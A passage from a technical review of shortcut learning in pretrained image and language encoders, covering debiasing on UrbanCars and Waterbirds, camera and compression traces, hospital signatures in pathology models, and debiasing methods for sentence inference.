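W can make the differences between cars larger relative to the differences between backgrounds. A classifier that favours small weights will then rely more on the cars. Similarly, in the four-group model of pretraining, a classifier trained on biased data relied most on the larger coordinate.

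With the map and a linear head, worst-group accuracy averaged 81.18% over three runs, up from 38.71%, and overall accuracy was 90.59%. The main table also gives 81.18% as the baseline's overall accuracy, but the supplement gives 83.87%, which is probably correct because it matches the 45.16-point gap between overall and worst-group accuracy stated in the main text.

The map also averaged 81.18% on the worst group with the cosine rule, with a standard deviation of 2.28 points. This result is less certain because a single run in the supplement reached only 66.13%.

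Both parts of the loss seem to matter. In single runs with a linear head, pushing alone reached 48.4% on the worst group, pulling alone reached 6.5%, and the two together reached 83.9%. The researchers chose the thresholds and margins using validation data, and UrbanCars' standard validation set has no correlation between class and shortcuts. Someone with only biased data might choose worse settings. The method also needs some bias-conflicting images, because without them no two images from different classes would share a shortcut.

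On Waterbirds, the map raised the linear head's worst-group accuracy from 73.7% to 80.0%, a much smaller gain than on UrbanCars. All these results come from one recent preprint, so they need independent replication.

### Encoders trained with and without captions

Mertia and colleagues also tested the map on DINOv3 and on SigLIP, another encoder trained on image-text pairs, in single runs with a linear head.

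| Encoder | Captions in pretraining | Overall, no debiasing | Worst group, no debiasing | Overall, with map | Worst group, with map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Yes | 83.87% | 38.71% | 90.93% | 83.87% |
| SigLIP | Yes | 87.70% | 62.90% | 92.54% | 87.10% |
| DINOv3 | No | 92.34% | 80.65% | 93.15% | 83.87% |

Without debiasing, DINOv3 classified about 50 of the 62 images in the worst group correctly, compared with 24 for CLIP. Replacing CLIP with DINOv3 helped almost as much as training the map on CLIP's features. With the map, DINOv3 classified only two more images correctly, so this run is weak evidence that the map helps an encoder that already does well.

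The linear heads learned from the same biased labels, so the difference between the encoders comes from their features. Captions that mention the surroundings might make CLIP's features more sensitive to both shortcuts, but the difference shouldn't be attributed to captions alone. The encoders also differ in their training images and other details, and SigLIP did much better than CLIP even though it also learned from captions. Pretraining two otherwise identical encoders on the same images, one with captions and one without, would better test the effect of captions.

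DINOv3's strong result also shows a limitation of text-guided debiasing. RoboShot, PRISM and SEM need text features in the same space as the image features, so they can't be applied directly to an image encoder that has no paired text encoder.

### Entangled features with a single shortcut

Class and shortcut information can be hard to separate even when there is only one shortcut and researchers know exactly where it is. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) used masks of the birds in Waterbirds to measure how much each frozen feature depended on the bird and how much on the background. They then discarded the features that depended most on the background.

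Keeping only 100 of the 2,048 features from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet raised a linear classifier's worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%. For DINOv2, a self-supervised transformer, keeping 100 features lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.5% to 79.8%. The most likely explanation is that DINOv2's individual features mix bird and background information, so deleting one removes some of both.

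The researchers then trained a linear autoencoder to rearrange the features into three parts, one for the bird, one for the background and one for everything else. They used group labels, sampled the groups equally and added a penalty for information shared between the bird and background parts. The table shows worst-group accuracy for linear classifiers trained on the original features and on the bird part alone. The last column shows the result of training on the original features with equal numbers of land and water backgrounds, as an estimate of what a linear classifier could achieve.

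| Encoder | Original features | Bird part only | Balanced backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.2% | 78.7% | 82.9% |
| RegNetY | 83.5% | 87.4% | 94.1% |
| DINOv2 | 88.5% | 93.5% | 94.6% |

A linear transformation can therefore separate much of the class information from the shortcut even when deleting individual features can't. But unlike the map trained on similar pairs, this autoencoder needs background labels.

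DINOv2 was the only encoder with no clearly separate background features, yet it lost the least accuracy from training on biased backgrounds. It lost 6 points, compared with about 11 for RegNetY and 23 for ResNet-50. A shortcut that is entangled with other features is harder to remove, but a classifier won't necessarily rely on it heavily.

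## Camera, compression and hospital traces in pretrained encoders

Anyone who looks at UrbanCars images can see both shortcuts. Photographs also contain traces that people rarely notice, such as the effects of JPEG compression or of a particular camera. If these traces correlate with the class, a model can use them as shortcuts, and inspecting the images is unlikely to reveal the problem.

Recent tests found traces of the camera and image compression in many pretrained encoders. These traces were strongest in encoders trained on image-text pairs and generally weakest in self-supervised ones such as DINOv2. But the self-supervised encoders were trained with heavier image augmentations, which could explain the difference. In pathology, where most large encoders are self-supervised, the features usually reveal which hospital a tissue slide came from.

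### Measuring the traces and their effects

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 frozen encoders. To test whether the features contain a trace of compression, they saved ImageNet photographs, each with one of six JPEG settings chosen at random, and trained a linear probe to predict the setting from the features. Guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. They did the same for sharpening, resizing and the method of resizing.

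Researchers can't change which camera took an existing photograph, so to study camera settings the team collected 356,459 Flickr images that still had the metadata recorded by the camera. Cameras correlate with subjects, so a probe might guess the camera from the scene. To limit this, the team covered the central 95% of each image, which left too little for the encoders to recognise ImageNet classes, and tested the probe on images by photographers who were not in its training data.

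To measure how much the traces affect recognition, they used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the most common class among the training images with the most similar features. They tested each image twice. In one test, training images of the right class had the same JPEG settings as the test image and all other classes had different settings. In the other test, the wrong classes shared its settings and the right class did not. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, turned the difference in accuracy into a score called distraction:

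$$\Delta=\left|A_{\text{right class shares settings}}-A_{\text{wrong classes share settings}}\right|$$

If accuracy were 80% in the first test and 72% in the second, distraction would be 8 percentage points. An encoder whose features were unaffected by compression would have a distraction of zero.

This test is extreme because it builds a new training set around every test image. When Ramos and colleagues assigned the settings at random instead, accuracy was typically only slightly lower than when every image had the same settings. The traces therefore reduce accuracy mainly when they are correlated with the class.

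To study camera traces, the researchers took 730 pairs of photographs of the same object or scene, one with a smartphone and one with an older digital camera. The encoders were given one photograph and had to find the other in the pair. They did worse when the wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the photograph they were given. One encoder found almost every match when the wrong answers came from the other type of camera, but less than 85% when they came from the same type.

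### Which encoders contain the traces

Encoders trained on image-text pairs had the strongest traces. The best of them predicted JPEG settings, sharpening and resizing with more than 80% accuracy on ImageNet. Some encoders trained with labels, mainly ConvNeXt networks, also predicted these settings well. Self-supervised encoders were generally the worst at predicting processing settings and the least affected by them.

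The differences were smaller for cameras. All the image-text encoders identified the manufacturer more than 20% of the time, compared with 11.1% for random guessing. Some exceeded 30%, which no self-supervised encoder did, although self-supervised encoders scored best on some other camera settings.

Individual encoders also don't follow this ranking exactly. Ramos and colleagues checked how often an image's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or non-smartphone). The share was 70.0% for a CLIP model, 59.0% for SigLIP, 58.3% for the self-supervised MoCo v3 and 54.1% for DINOv2. It was lowest, at 53.1%, for a large transformer trained with labels. The kind of supervision alone therefore can't explain how strongly an encoder groups images by camera.

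### Tying compression to the class

Stojnić and colleagues argue that the traces come from shortcut learning. Images of some subjects tend to have similar camera or compression settings, so an encoder that learns to predict labels or captions benefits from detecting those settings. The natural correlations in ImageNet are weak. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), was 0.047 between JPEG settings and class in standard ImageNet and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k. Encoders pretrained on ImageNet-21k were more sensitive to the settings, but the two datasets differ in many other ways.

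A controlled experiment gives much better evidence. The researchers defined 22 JPEG settings and randomly assigned one to each ImageNet class. They recompressed every training image, using its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. At p = 0%, compression carries no information about the class. At p = 100%, knowing the setting narrows the 1,000 classes to about 45, which makes classification much easier.

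They trained a ResNet-50 with labels on each version. At p = 0, a probe predicted JPEG settings only about as well as guessing, and less well than with a network trained on the original images. As p rose, probe accuracy and distraction increased. With strong correlations, the network also became worse at recognising objects in the original test images, but better on test images that had the same link between class and compression. Two transformers gave similar results, as did an experiment that tied image size, rather than compression, to the class.

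Because the photographs and the training method stayed the same, the correlation must have caused these changes. Randomising the settings reduced the original network's traces, which is also consistent with this explanation. However, all these networks learned from labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether a self-supervised encoder would respond the same way.

Networks trained with a stronger correlation between JPEG compression and class also became better at predicting resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture, although the researchers had not changed how those were related to class. The networks seem to have learned to use fine pixel detail in general. All of them could detect compression in their early layers. In the deeper layers, this information became harder to read in the network trained on ordinary ImageNet and easier to read in the one trained with strong correlations.

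Stojnić and colleagues trained a network on images generated by Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same high-quality settings. The network was about as sensitive to the traces as one trained on ordinary photographs. The researchers suggest that Stable Diffusion had learned to reproduce traces from its own training images.

### Camera settings in captioned images

Captions can create similar correlations. About 40 million images in a version of the LAION web collection still have camera metadata. Stojnić and colleagues sorted these images' captions into 6,238 topics and found, for example, that pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

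They then built three sets of 6.4 million images and trained a network on each with CLIP's loss. One set was a random sample. In the second, they strengthened the correlation between topics and camera settings by keeping only the 40 most frequent topics for each combination of settings. In the third, they weakened it by evening out the topics within each combination.

| Training set | Correlation between topic and camera settings | Distraction by camera settings | Recognition of ImageNet classes |
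|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 0.396 | Highest | Worst |
| Random sample | 0.255 | Middle | Middle |
| Weaker | 0.166 | Usually lowest | Best |

The distraction results support the shortcut explanation, and two other architectures showed the same pattern. The probe results were less clear, so a stronger correlation seems to have changed the traces' effect on recognition more reliably than a probe's ability to detect them. The evidence is weaker than in the compression experiment because the three sets contain different photographs. Keeping only 40 topics for each combination of settings could make the training images less varied, which might explain some of the loss in recognition.

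### Whether the objective or the augmentation is responsible

Stojnić and colleagues attribute the lower sensitivity of DINO and DINOv2 to learning without labels or captions. But these methods also blur their training images, change their colours and turn some grey, while CLIP normally does not. Blurring removes fine detail, and colour changes alter the pixel patterns that a camera leaves behind. Heavy augmentation could therefore reduce the traces regardless of the training objective.

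Both teams tested augmentation while keeping the training objective fixed. Ramos and colleagues trained CLIP models with and without DINOv2's colour changes, greyscale conversion and blur. These augmentations greatly reduced both the traces of image processing and their effect on recognition. The reduction in camera traces was smaller and less consistent. When Stojnić and colleagues added the same three augmentations to labelled training, the models became considerably less sensitive to both kinds of trace. Blur alone made them less sensitive to processing traces but had little effect on their sensitivity to camera traces.

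| Objective | Without the three augmentations | With the three augmentations |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Stronger traces | Weaker traces |
| Captions | Stronger traces | Weaker traces |
| View matching | Not tested | Mostly weak traces, but different training images |

Augmentation clearly matters, but without results from a self-supervised encoder trained without it, nobody can tell how much the objective contributes. Those missing results are the most important ones for separating the two explanations. SigLIP complicates both explanations because it learns from captions without heavy augmentation, yet its features contain less information about JPEG settings than those of other image-text encoders.

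There is also reason to expect view matching to pick up traces on its own, because two crops of one photograph share the same camera and compression, and detecting these helps an encoder recognise that the crops match. Stojnić and colleagues use this to explain why the DINO encoders still contain some traces. The random bits that Chen, Luo and Li added to images helped encoders match views in the same way, although the bits were unrelated to any class.

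Researchers could test both explanations by training encoders with labels, captions and view matching on the same recompressed photographs, with and without the three augmentations, and varying how strongly compression predicts the class. The most informative case is view matching without the augmentations when compression is assigned at random. A network trained with labels learned almost nothing about compression under those conditions. If the view-matching encoder learned to detect compression, correlations with labels or captions could not be the cause. If it detected compression only when compression predicted the class, the correlation would matter even without labels.

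SimCLR learns poor features when it uses cropping without colour distortion, so a low distraction score in this comparison might only reflect an encoder that recognises little. Including a masked autoencoder would help, because it can learn useful features without colour changes or blur.

Augmentations that remove one kind of shortcut can leave another in place or favour it, as cropping can with visible backgrounds. Good results on camera traces are therefore weak evidence that the same encoder doesn't rely on backgrounds, such as the sea behind a gull.

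### Correcting a finished encoder

Retraining a large encoder with different augmentations is expensive, so Stojnić and colleagues also tried adding a linear layer f to finished encoders. They train it in alternation with a probe h. The probe learns to predict JPEG settings from the changed features, and then the layer learns to make this harder. For N images with features x<sub>i</sub> and JPEG settings m<sub>i</sub>, the layer's loss is

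$$\mathcal L=-\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i\log\sigma(a_i)-\frac{\beta}{N^2}\sum_{\substack{i\neq j\\ m_i=m_j}}\log\sigma(-b_{ij})+\frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\!\left(u\,\|\,h(f(x_i))\right)$$

where a<sub>i</sub> = f(x<sub>i</sub>)<sup>⊤</sup>x<sub>i</sub>/τ is the similarity between an image's new and old features, b<sub>ij</sub> = f(x<sub>i</sub>)<sup>⊤</sup>f(x<sub>j</sub>)/τ is the similarity between the new features of two images, σ is the logistic function, τ is a temperature, u gives equal probability to every setting, and α, β and γ are weights. The α term keeps the new features close to the old ones. The β term pushes apart images with the same JPEG settings, and the γ term is lowest when the probe's predictions are no better than a uniform guess.

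The table compares this layer with the three augmentations for a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet. Distraction is in percentage points.

| Measure | Original | Augmentations | Linear layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy, JPEG settings (chance 16.7%) | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 24.7% |
| Probe accuracy, resizing (chance 33.3%) | 63.4% | 53.1% | 56.1% | 46.9% |
| Probe accuracy, camera manufacturer (chance 11.1%) | 23.8% | 21.4% | 19.4% | 18.9% |
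| Distraction by JPEG settings | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Distraction by resizing | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Distraction by camera type | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet classes | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

The linear layer reduced the effect of JPEG settings on the nearest-neighbour classifier by about 70%, but lowered the probe's accuracy by only six points. The probe could still recover much of the information about JPEG settings after these settings had almost stopped affecting the classifier, so probe accuracy alone would have made the correction look much less successful.

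The layer learned only from JPEG settings, but it also reduced distraction from resizing and camera type. On UrbanCars, however, making a model ignore one shortcut increased its reliance on the other. These findings may be compatible. Compression, resizing and cameras all affect fine pixel detail, so an encoder may represent them in overlapping directions, while the UrbanCars shortcuts, such as a background and a cow, are different objects in different parts of the image.

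Stojnić and colleagues tested the layer on finished encoders including CLIP, SigLIP, DINO and DINOv2. It consistently reduced their sensitivity to the traces, and the researchers report that recognition stayed the same or improved slightly. The layer also often improved accuracy on corrupted photographs, drawings and other unusual versions of ImageNet images, especially for the most sensitive encoders, but sometimes lowered it for less sensitive ones such as DINOv2. The correction is therefore more clearly worthwhile for CLIP than for a self-supervised encoder that already has weak traces.

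The traces are useful for some tasks. Networks trained with a strong link between compression and class were better at telling generated images from photographs, so removing the traces could make an encoder worse at this task.

### From source datasets to hospitals

Features can also reveal where an image was collected. Researchers have known since 2011 that a classifier can often identify which dataset a photograph comes from. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with much larger web collections. A modern network identified the source of 84.7% of new images from three datasets, where guessing would be right a third of the time. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%.

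When a self-supervised encoder was pretrained on the combined images without source labels, a linear classifier on its frozen features could still identify an image's source with about 78% accuracy, so pretraining had preserved most of the information that distinguishes the collections.

This is not yet evidence of a shortcut, because the source becomes one only if it correlates with the label, for example if most pictures of one class come from one website. The source may be recognisable from the subjects people photograph as well as from low-level traces, and Liu and He found that learning to classify datasets also produced features useful for recognising objects.

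Such correlations are common in medicine because hospitals treat different patients and prepare their samples differently. Pathologists examine thin slices of stained tissue, and laboratories vary in how they cut, stain and scan them. Some of the resulting differences are visible as changes in colour, but others are hard to see. Pathology is also a useful test of self-supervision because many of its encoders were trained on large numbers of slides with DINO, DINOv2 or similar objectives.

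### How pathology encoders rank

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, compared ten public encoders on 2,000 image patches from five medical centres and five types of cancer. For each patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar features. Their robustness index is

$$R_{50}=\frac{\text{number of neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{number of neighbours from the same centre}}$$

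with both numbers summed over all patches. An index above 1 means that neighbours are more likely to share a cancer type than a centre. The table shows the index for six encoders, along with the accuracy of linear classifiers that predicted the centre and the cancer type. The accuracies for the two Virchow models are for the shorter of their two feature vectors.

| Encoder | Robustness index | Centre | Cancer type |
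|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 95.7% | 78.6% |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 96.0% | 75.4% |
| Virchow | 0.93 | 93.2% | 72.7% |
| UNI | 0.88 | 95.6% | 71.3% |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 98.7% | 82.9% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 99.3% | 83.0% |

Only Virchow2 scored above 1. Newer versions weren't always better, since Phikon-v2 scored lower than Phikon. Virchow2's features reveal the centre slightly more accurately than Virchow's, even though Virchow2's index is much higher. Virchow2 stands out because cancer type has more influence on which patches are similar, not because it has lost the information about the centre.

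The index depends on the dataset. The five cancer types and the five centres here happen to have the same set of group sizes, so features with no useful information would also score about 1. An index near 1 is therefore a good sign only if the encoder also recognises cancer types well.

High accuracy in classifying cancer types can also be misleading. Phikon-v2 had the highest accuracy but the lowest index, and de Jong and colleagues suspect that information about the centre contributes to such high accuracy. Five of the 25 combinations of centre and cancer type are missing from the dataset, so a model that recognises the centre can rule out some cancer types.

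Their analysis of errors gives more direct evidence that the traces affect predictions. When a nearest-neighbour classifier chose the wrong cancer type, they checked which centres the misleading neighbours came from. If the centre had no influence, 20% of these neighbours would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre more than 95% of the time. Linear classifiers also tended to misclassify the patches on which nearest-neighbour classifiers made centre-related errors.

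In a larger comparison, *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) introduced PathoROB, a benchmark with images from 34 medical centres, and found similar weaknesses in all 20 encoders they tested. The encoders' robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer, and those trained on more data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.692). The encoders also differ in size and training method, so the correlation doesn't show that more data caused the higher scores.

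The ranking seems fairly stable. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) scored 20 encoders with a different measure on three benchmarks, and the rankings had a correlation of about 0.90. *Atlas 2* (2026) claims that its three new encoders are the most robust, but their developers made that comparison.

These results suggest that labels and captions don't cause all such traces. The encoders learned to distinguish hospitals even though they were trained mainly by matching views or reconstructing hidden content. The training objective was often one that produces only weak camera traces on ordinary photographs. Hospital traces may persist because staining and tissue preparation affect the whole slide, so their effects remain recognisable after cropping and blurring.

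### When the hospital predicts the diagnosis

Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, tested what happens when a classifier can use a hospital's signature as a shortcut. They trained linear classifiers on frozen features to tell tumour from normal tissue in lymph node slides from two Dutch hospitals. Every training set had 30,000 patches, half of them tumour, but the researchers varied how many of the tumour patches came from each hospital.

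In the balanced version, half the patches from each hospital showed a tumour. In the most biased version, every tumour patch came from one hospital and every normal patch from the other. The test set always reversed this pairing of hospital and label, so all its images were bias-conflicting for a classifier trained on biased data.

With balanced training data, accuracy was above 90%. It dropped considerably when 83% of one hospital's patches and 17% of the other's showed tumours. When hospital and tumour status were fully correlated, accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing, and the classifiers were mostly recognising the hospital.

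The encoders were the same in every version, so the change in the labelled data caused the drop. Their features contained what a classifier needed to recognise tumours, but also made it easy for the classifier to rely on the hospital instead. In the features that Kömen and colleagues examined, a tumour patch could be as far from tumour patches from the other hospital as from normal patches from its own hospital.

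Newer encoders such as UNI and Virchow were somewhat more accurate than older ones when the correlation was partial, even though a probe could generally predict the hospital better from their features. Better tumour features may have compensated for the stronger hospital traces. As with Virchow2's index, how poorly a probe predicts the hospital should not be the only criterion for choosing an encoder.

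### How far the corrections help

Stain normalisation changes the colours of each image to match a reference, which removes some of the most obvious colour differences but leaves subtler ones. Kömen and colleagues applied two common versions to the images before passing them to the encoders. For most encoders, a linear probe could still identify the hospital with more than 97% accuracy on the lymph node slides and more than 80% on lung cancer slides from five centres. Normalisation improved tumour classifiers trained on biased data, but those trained with the full correlation still did worse than guessing.

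Batch correction adjusts the features to reduce differences between hospitals. Kömen and colleagues later found that applying corrections after pretraining and choosing a more robust encoder considerably reduced the risk of errors but did not remove it. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that some accuracy was still lost across medical centres even when stain normalisation and batch correction were used together.

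Such corrections may have a limit. If one hospital treats more patients with advanced cancer, part of the difference between hospitals is medically relevant, and removing all of it would also remove information about the disease. For this reason, de Jong and colleagues argue that cleanly removing a hospital's influence after pretraining is unlikely to be possible.

Balancing the labelled data worked much better than stain normalisation in the lymph node experiment. It brought accuracy above 90% without changing the encoder, but it requires tumour and normal tissue from every hospital, so it wouldn't work for a rare disease that only one hospital treats.

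Other recent work trains the encoder to ignore the differences. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, add a small set of trainable weights to an existing encoder and train them with strong augmentations. They report fewer signs of dataset-specific information in the resulting models. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses matched images of the same tissue with different stains or scanners. Matching these images trains the encoder to represent the tissue rather than the stain or scanner, much as matching the same bird on different backgrounds would for Waterbirds. Unlike most augmentations, the matched images contain real differences between scanners, but getting them requires processing or scanning the same tissue more than once.

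## Debiasing language models on sentence inference

Nearly all current text classifiers start from a self-supervised language model, so studies of bias in text compare pretrained models with one another or with networks that had little or no pretraining.

Pretraining seems to reduce reliance on shortcuts in sentence inference, as long as the labelled data contain some exceptions to them. Debiasing improves answers further, but several common methods also make the shortcuts easier to extract from the models' features.

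### Overlap, negation and the HANS test

In natural language inference, a model must decide whether a premise sentence entails a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it, or does neither. The most widely used training set, MNLI, has about 393,000 pairs.

In many of the pairs labelled as entailment, the hypothesis reuses the premise's words, so a model can use word overlap as a shortcut. This works for the premise "The judge thanked the lawyer who left the room" and the hypothesis "The judge thanked the lawyer". It fails for this pair:

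- Premise: The judge who thanked the lawyer left the room.
- Hypothesis: The lawyer left the room.

Every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, in the same order, but it was the judge who left.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built the HANS test set in 2019 from 30,000 pairs like these. Every pair has complete overlap, but the premise entails the hypothesis in only half of them. A model that relies only on overlap would score 50% on the whole set and 0% on the half without entailment. In the three categories of HANS, the hypothesis reuses words from the premise in any order, copies a run of consecutive words (as in the example), or copies a complete phrase.

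The other well-known shortcut is negation. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found in *UNMASK* that 53% of MNLI pairs with a negative word in the hypothesis were contradictions, in a sample where each label made up a third.

### Learning from a few exceptions

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) asked why pretrained models do better on HANS. They trained BERT on MNLI, starting from either random or pretrained weights. They also tested RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained on about ten times as much text. The figures in the table are averages over five runs, except those for ESIM, an older sentence-pair network, which come from earlier work.

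| Model | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, random weights | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| ESIM | 78.1% | 49.1% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% |

The two BERT-base models had the same architecture and labelled data, so pretraining caused the 12.6-point difference on HANS. Larger models and more pretraining text helped further.

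MNLI contains exceptions to the overlap shortcut. Tu and colleagues counted 727 pairs with complete overlap but no entailment. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) used a set that implies about 9,300 training pairs with complete overlap, so overlap correctly predicts entailment in roughly 92% of them, close to the 95% correlation in Waterbirds.

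To test whether the exceptions mattered, Tu and colleagues sorted the pairs without entailment by overlap and removed those with the most. After they removed 6.4% of the training data this way, most pretrained models did no better than guessing on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs had little effect. But 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, so the models probably also learned from pairs with high but incomplete overlap.

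A smaller intervention on another task gives more precise evidence. Quora Question Pairs asks whether two questions mean the same thing, and its matching test set, PAWS, contains questions that differ mainly in word order. Tu and colleagues trained BERT on the Quora data together with several inference datasets. Removing 228 exceptions from the Quora data lowered accuracy on PAWS from 45.9% to 38.2%, while removing 228 random pairs lowered it to 44.3%.

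Pretraining did not help on PAWS without the extra datasets. BERT-base scored 36.1% with pretraining and 40.6% when trained from random weights. The PAWS sentences are longer and more complex, and models trained directly on PAWS learned it much more slowly than HANS. Pretraining may therefore reduce the number of exceptions a model needs, but the model still needs many to learn a difficult distinction.

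The models also needed more fine-tuning to learn the exceptions. Accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three epochs, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. In an earlier result with less fine-tuning, BERT-base scored only 53.8% on HANS. Someone who stops training when MNLI accuracy levels off could mistake unfinished learning for a bias inherited from pretraining.

As on Waterbirds, pretraining reduced the effect of biased labelled data, contrary to the rule proposed in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*. Better features probably made exceptions to the bias easier to learn, but they couldn't replace exceptions that were missing from the data.

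### How product of experts works

Product of experts is a debiasing loss that combines the main model with a second model that relies on the shortcut. The biased model might receive only measures of word overlap, or it might be a very small language model that learns little beyond the easiest cues. If p<sub>b</sub> and p<sub>m</sub> are the biased and main models' probabilities, the combined prediction is

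$$p_c(y\mid x)=\frac{p_b(y\mid x)\,p_m(y\mid x)}{\sum_k p_b(k\mid x)\,p_m(k\mid x)}$$

and the loss is −log p<sub>c</sub> for the true label. At test time, only the main model makes predictions.

Suppose the two classes are entailment and no entailment, and a pair has complete overlap. The biased model gives entailment a probability of 0.9, and the main model gives it 0.5. The combined probability of entailment is then 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. The gradient on the main model's score for the true label is 1 minus the combined probability of that label, so it is 0.1 if the true label is entailment and 0.9 if it is no entailment.

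| True label | Combined probability of true label | Loss | Gradient | Gradient in ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| No entailment | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The pair that follows the shortcut has a fifth of its usual influence, and the exception has nearly twice its usual influence. The arithmetic is the same as in uLA's logit adjustment, but the correction here uses the biased model's probabilities directly instead of counts of its predictions.

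Debiased focal loss, a related method, multiplies the ordinary loss by (1 − p<sub>b</sub>)<sup>γ</sup>, where p<sub>b</sub> is the biased model's probability for the true label. With γ = 2, the first pair would have a weight of 0.01 and the second 0.81.

### Counting the bits needed to encode a shortcut

Mendelson and Belinkov tested whether debiasing losses remove the shortcut from BERT's features. They froze each fine-tuned model and trained a linear probe to predict whether a premise-hypothesis pair had the shortcut, for example whether every word of the hypothesis appeared in the premise. Half the pairs had it, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

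Probe accuracy doesn't show how much data or effort the probe needed, so they also measured description length, the number of bits needed to send the shortcut labels to someone who already has the features. Sending a yes-or-no label without using the features takes one bit. In online coding, the sender transmits a first block of labels this way, and both sides train the same probe on it. Each label in the next block then takes −log<sub>2</sub>(p) bits, where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. After each block, both sides retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far. If the shortcut is easy to read from the features, the probe soon makes confident, correct predictions and the total stays low.

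For N labels with K possible values, the result is the compression

$$C=\frac{N\log_2K}{L_{\text{online}}}$$

where L<sub>online</sub> is the total number of bits sent. A compression of 4 means that each yes-or-no label cost a quarter of a bit on average.

The table shows results for word overlap on MNLI. The last column is accuracy on the any-order HANS pairs for which word overlap is misleading.

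| Model | Compression | Bits per label | Accuracy where overlap misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, random weights | 1.4 | 0.71 | – |
| BERT, pretrained only | 1.9 | 0.53 | – |
| BERT, ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 0.31 | 38.9% |
| Product of experts, overlap features | 4.0 | 0.25 | 65.3% |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 0.22 | 53.2% |
| Debiased focal loss, small biased model | 4.9 | 0.20 | 74.0% |

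Confidence regularisation makes a teacher's predictions less confident where the shortcut is strong, then trains the main model to copy them. All the debiased models did better on the misleading pairs, but the overlap was easier to detect in their features than after ordinary fine-tuning.

The first three rows matter most for whether the bias came from pretraining. Pretraining made overlap somewhat easier to read than in a random network, but fine-tuning on MNLI had a larger effect. The labelled data and the debiasing loss therefore account for most of the increase. Pretraining could still make overlap easier to learn later. Testing that would require pretraining two language models on text with different patterns of word repetition, then fine-tuning them in the same way.

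Mendelson and Belinkov also found a positive correlation between robustness and compression in six of seven combinations of dataset and shortcut. Each correlation covers only six to eight models, and none is statistically significant on its own. A test within one method is more convincing. When they raised γ in debiased focal loss from 1 to 4, both overlap and runs of copied words became easier to extract.

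One exception was on SNLI, an older inference dataset, where compression for overlap was 4.6 with ordinary fine-tuning and only 4.2 with confidence regularisation. Yet confidence regularisation raised accuracy on the misleading pairs from 48.4% to 62.0%. Accuracy can therefore improve without the shortcut becoming more readable.

### Why debiasing might make a shortcut easier to read

One explanation is that the loss itself requires the main model to represent the shortcut. If training makes the combined prediction match the true probabilities p(y | x), the main model must end up with

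$$p_m(y\mid x)\propto\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_b(y\mid x)}.$$

Suppose two sentence pairs are equally clear cases of entailment, each with a true probability of 0.99. The first has complete overlap and the biased model gives entailment a probability of 0.9, so the main model should give it 0.917. The second has little overlap and the biased model gives entailment a probability of 0.3, so the main model should give it 0.996. Because the main model's output depends on overlap, its features have to contain information about overlap.

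For debiased focal loss, the corresponding solution is p<sub>m</sub> ∝ p(y | x)(1 − p<sub>b</sub>(y | x))<sup>γ</sup>. A larger γ makes the output depend more on the biased model, which fits the experiment with γ. Real training doesn't reach these solutions exactly, but the calculation shows that a model can represent a shortcut to correct for it.

Overlap may also be useful for the task. To see that the lawyer didn't leave the room, a model has to match the words of the two sentences and then compare their roles. Features that support this comparison could easily reveal overlap as well. Mendelson and Belinkov accept that greater extractability isn't necessarily bad.

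Debiasing could instead have made all linguistic information easier to extract, but the results showed little sign of this. On nine probing tasks, such as predicting a sentence's tense or whether its subject is singular or plural, debiased models differed only slightly from ordinary ones on average.

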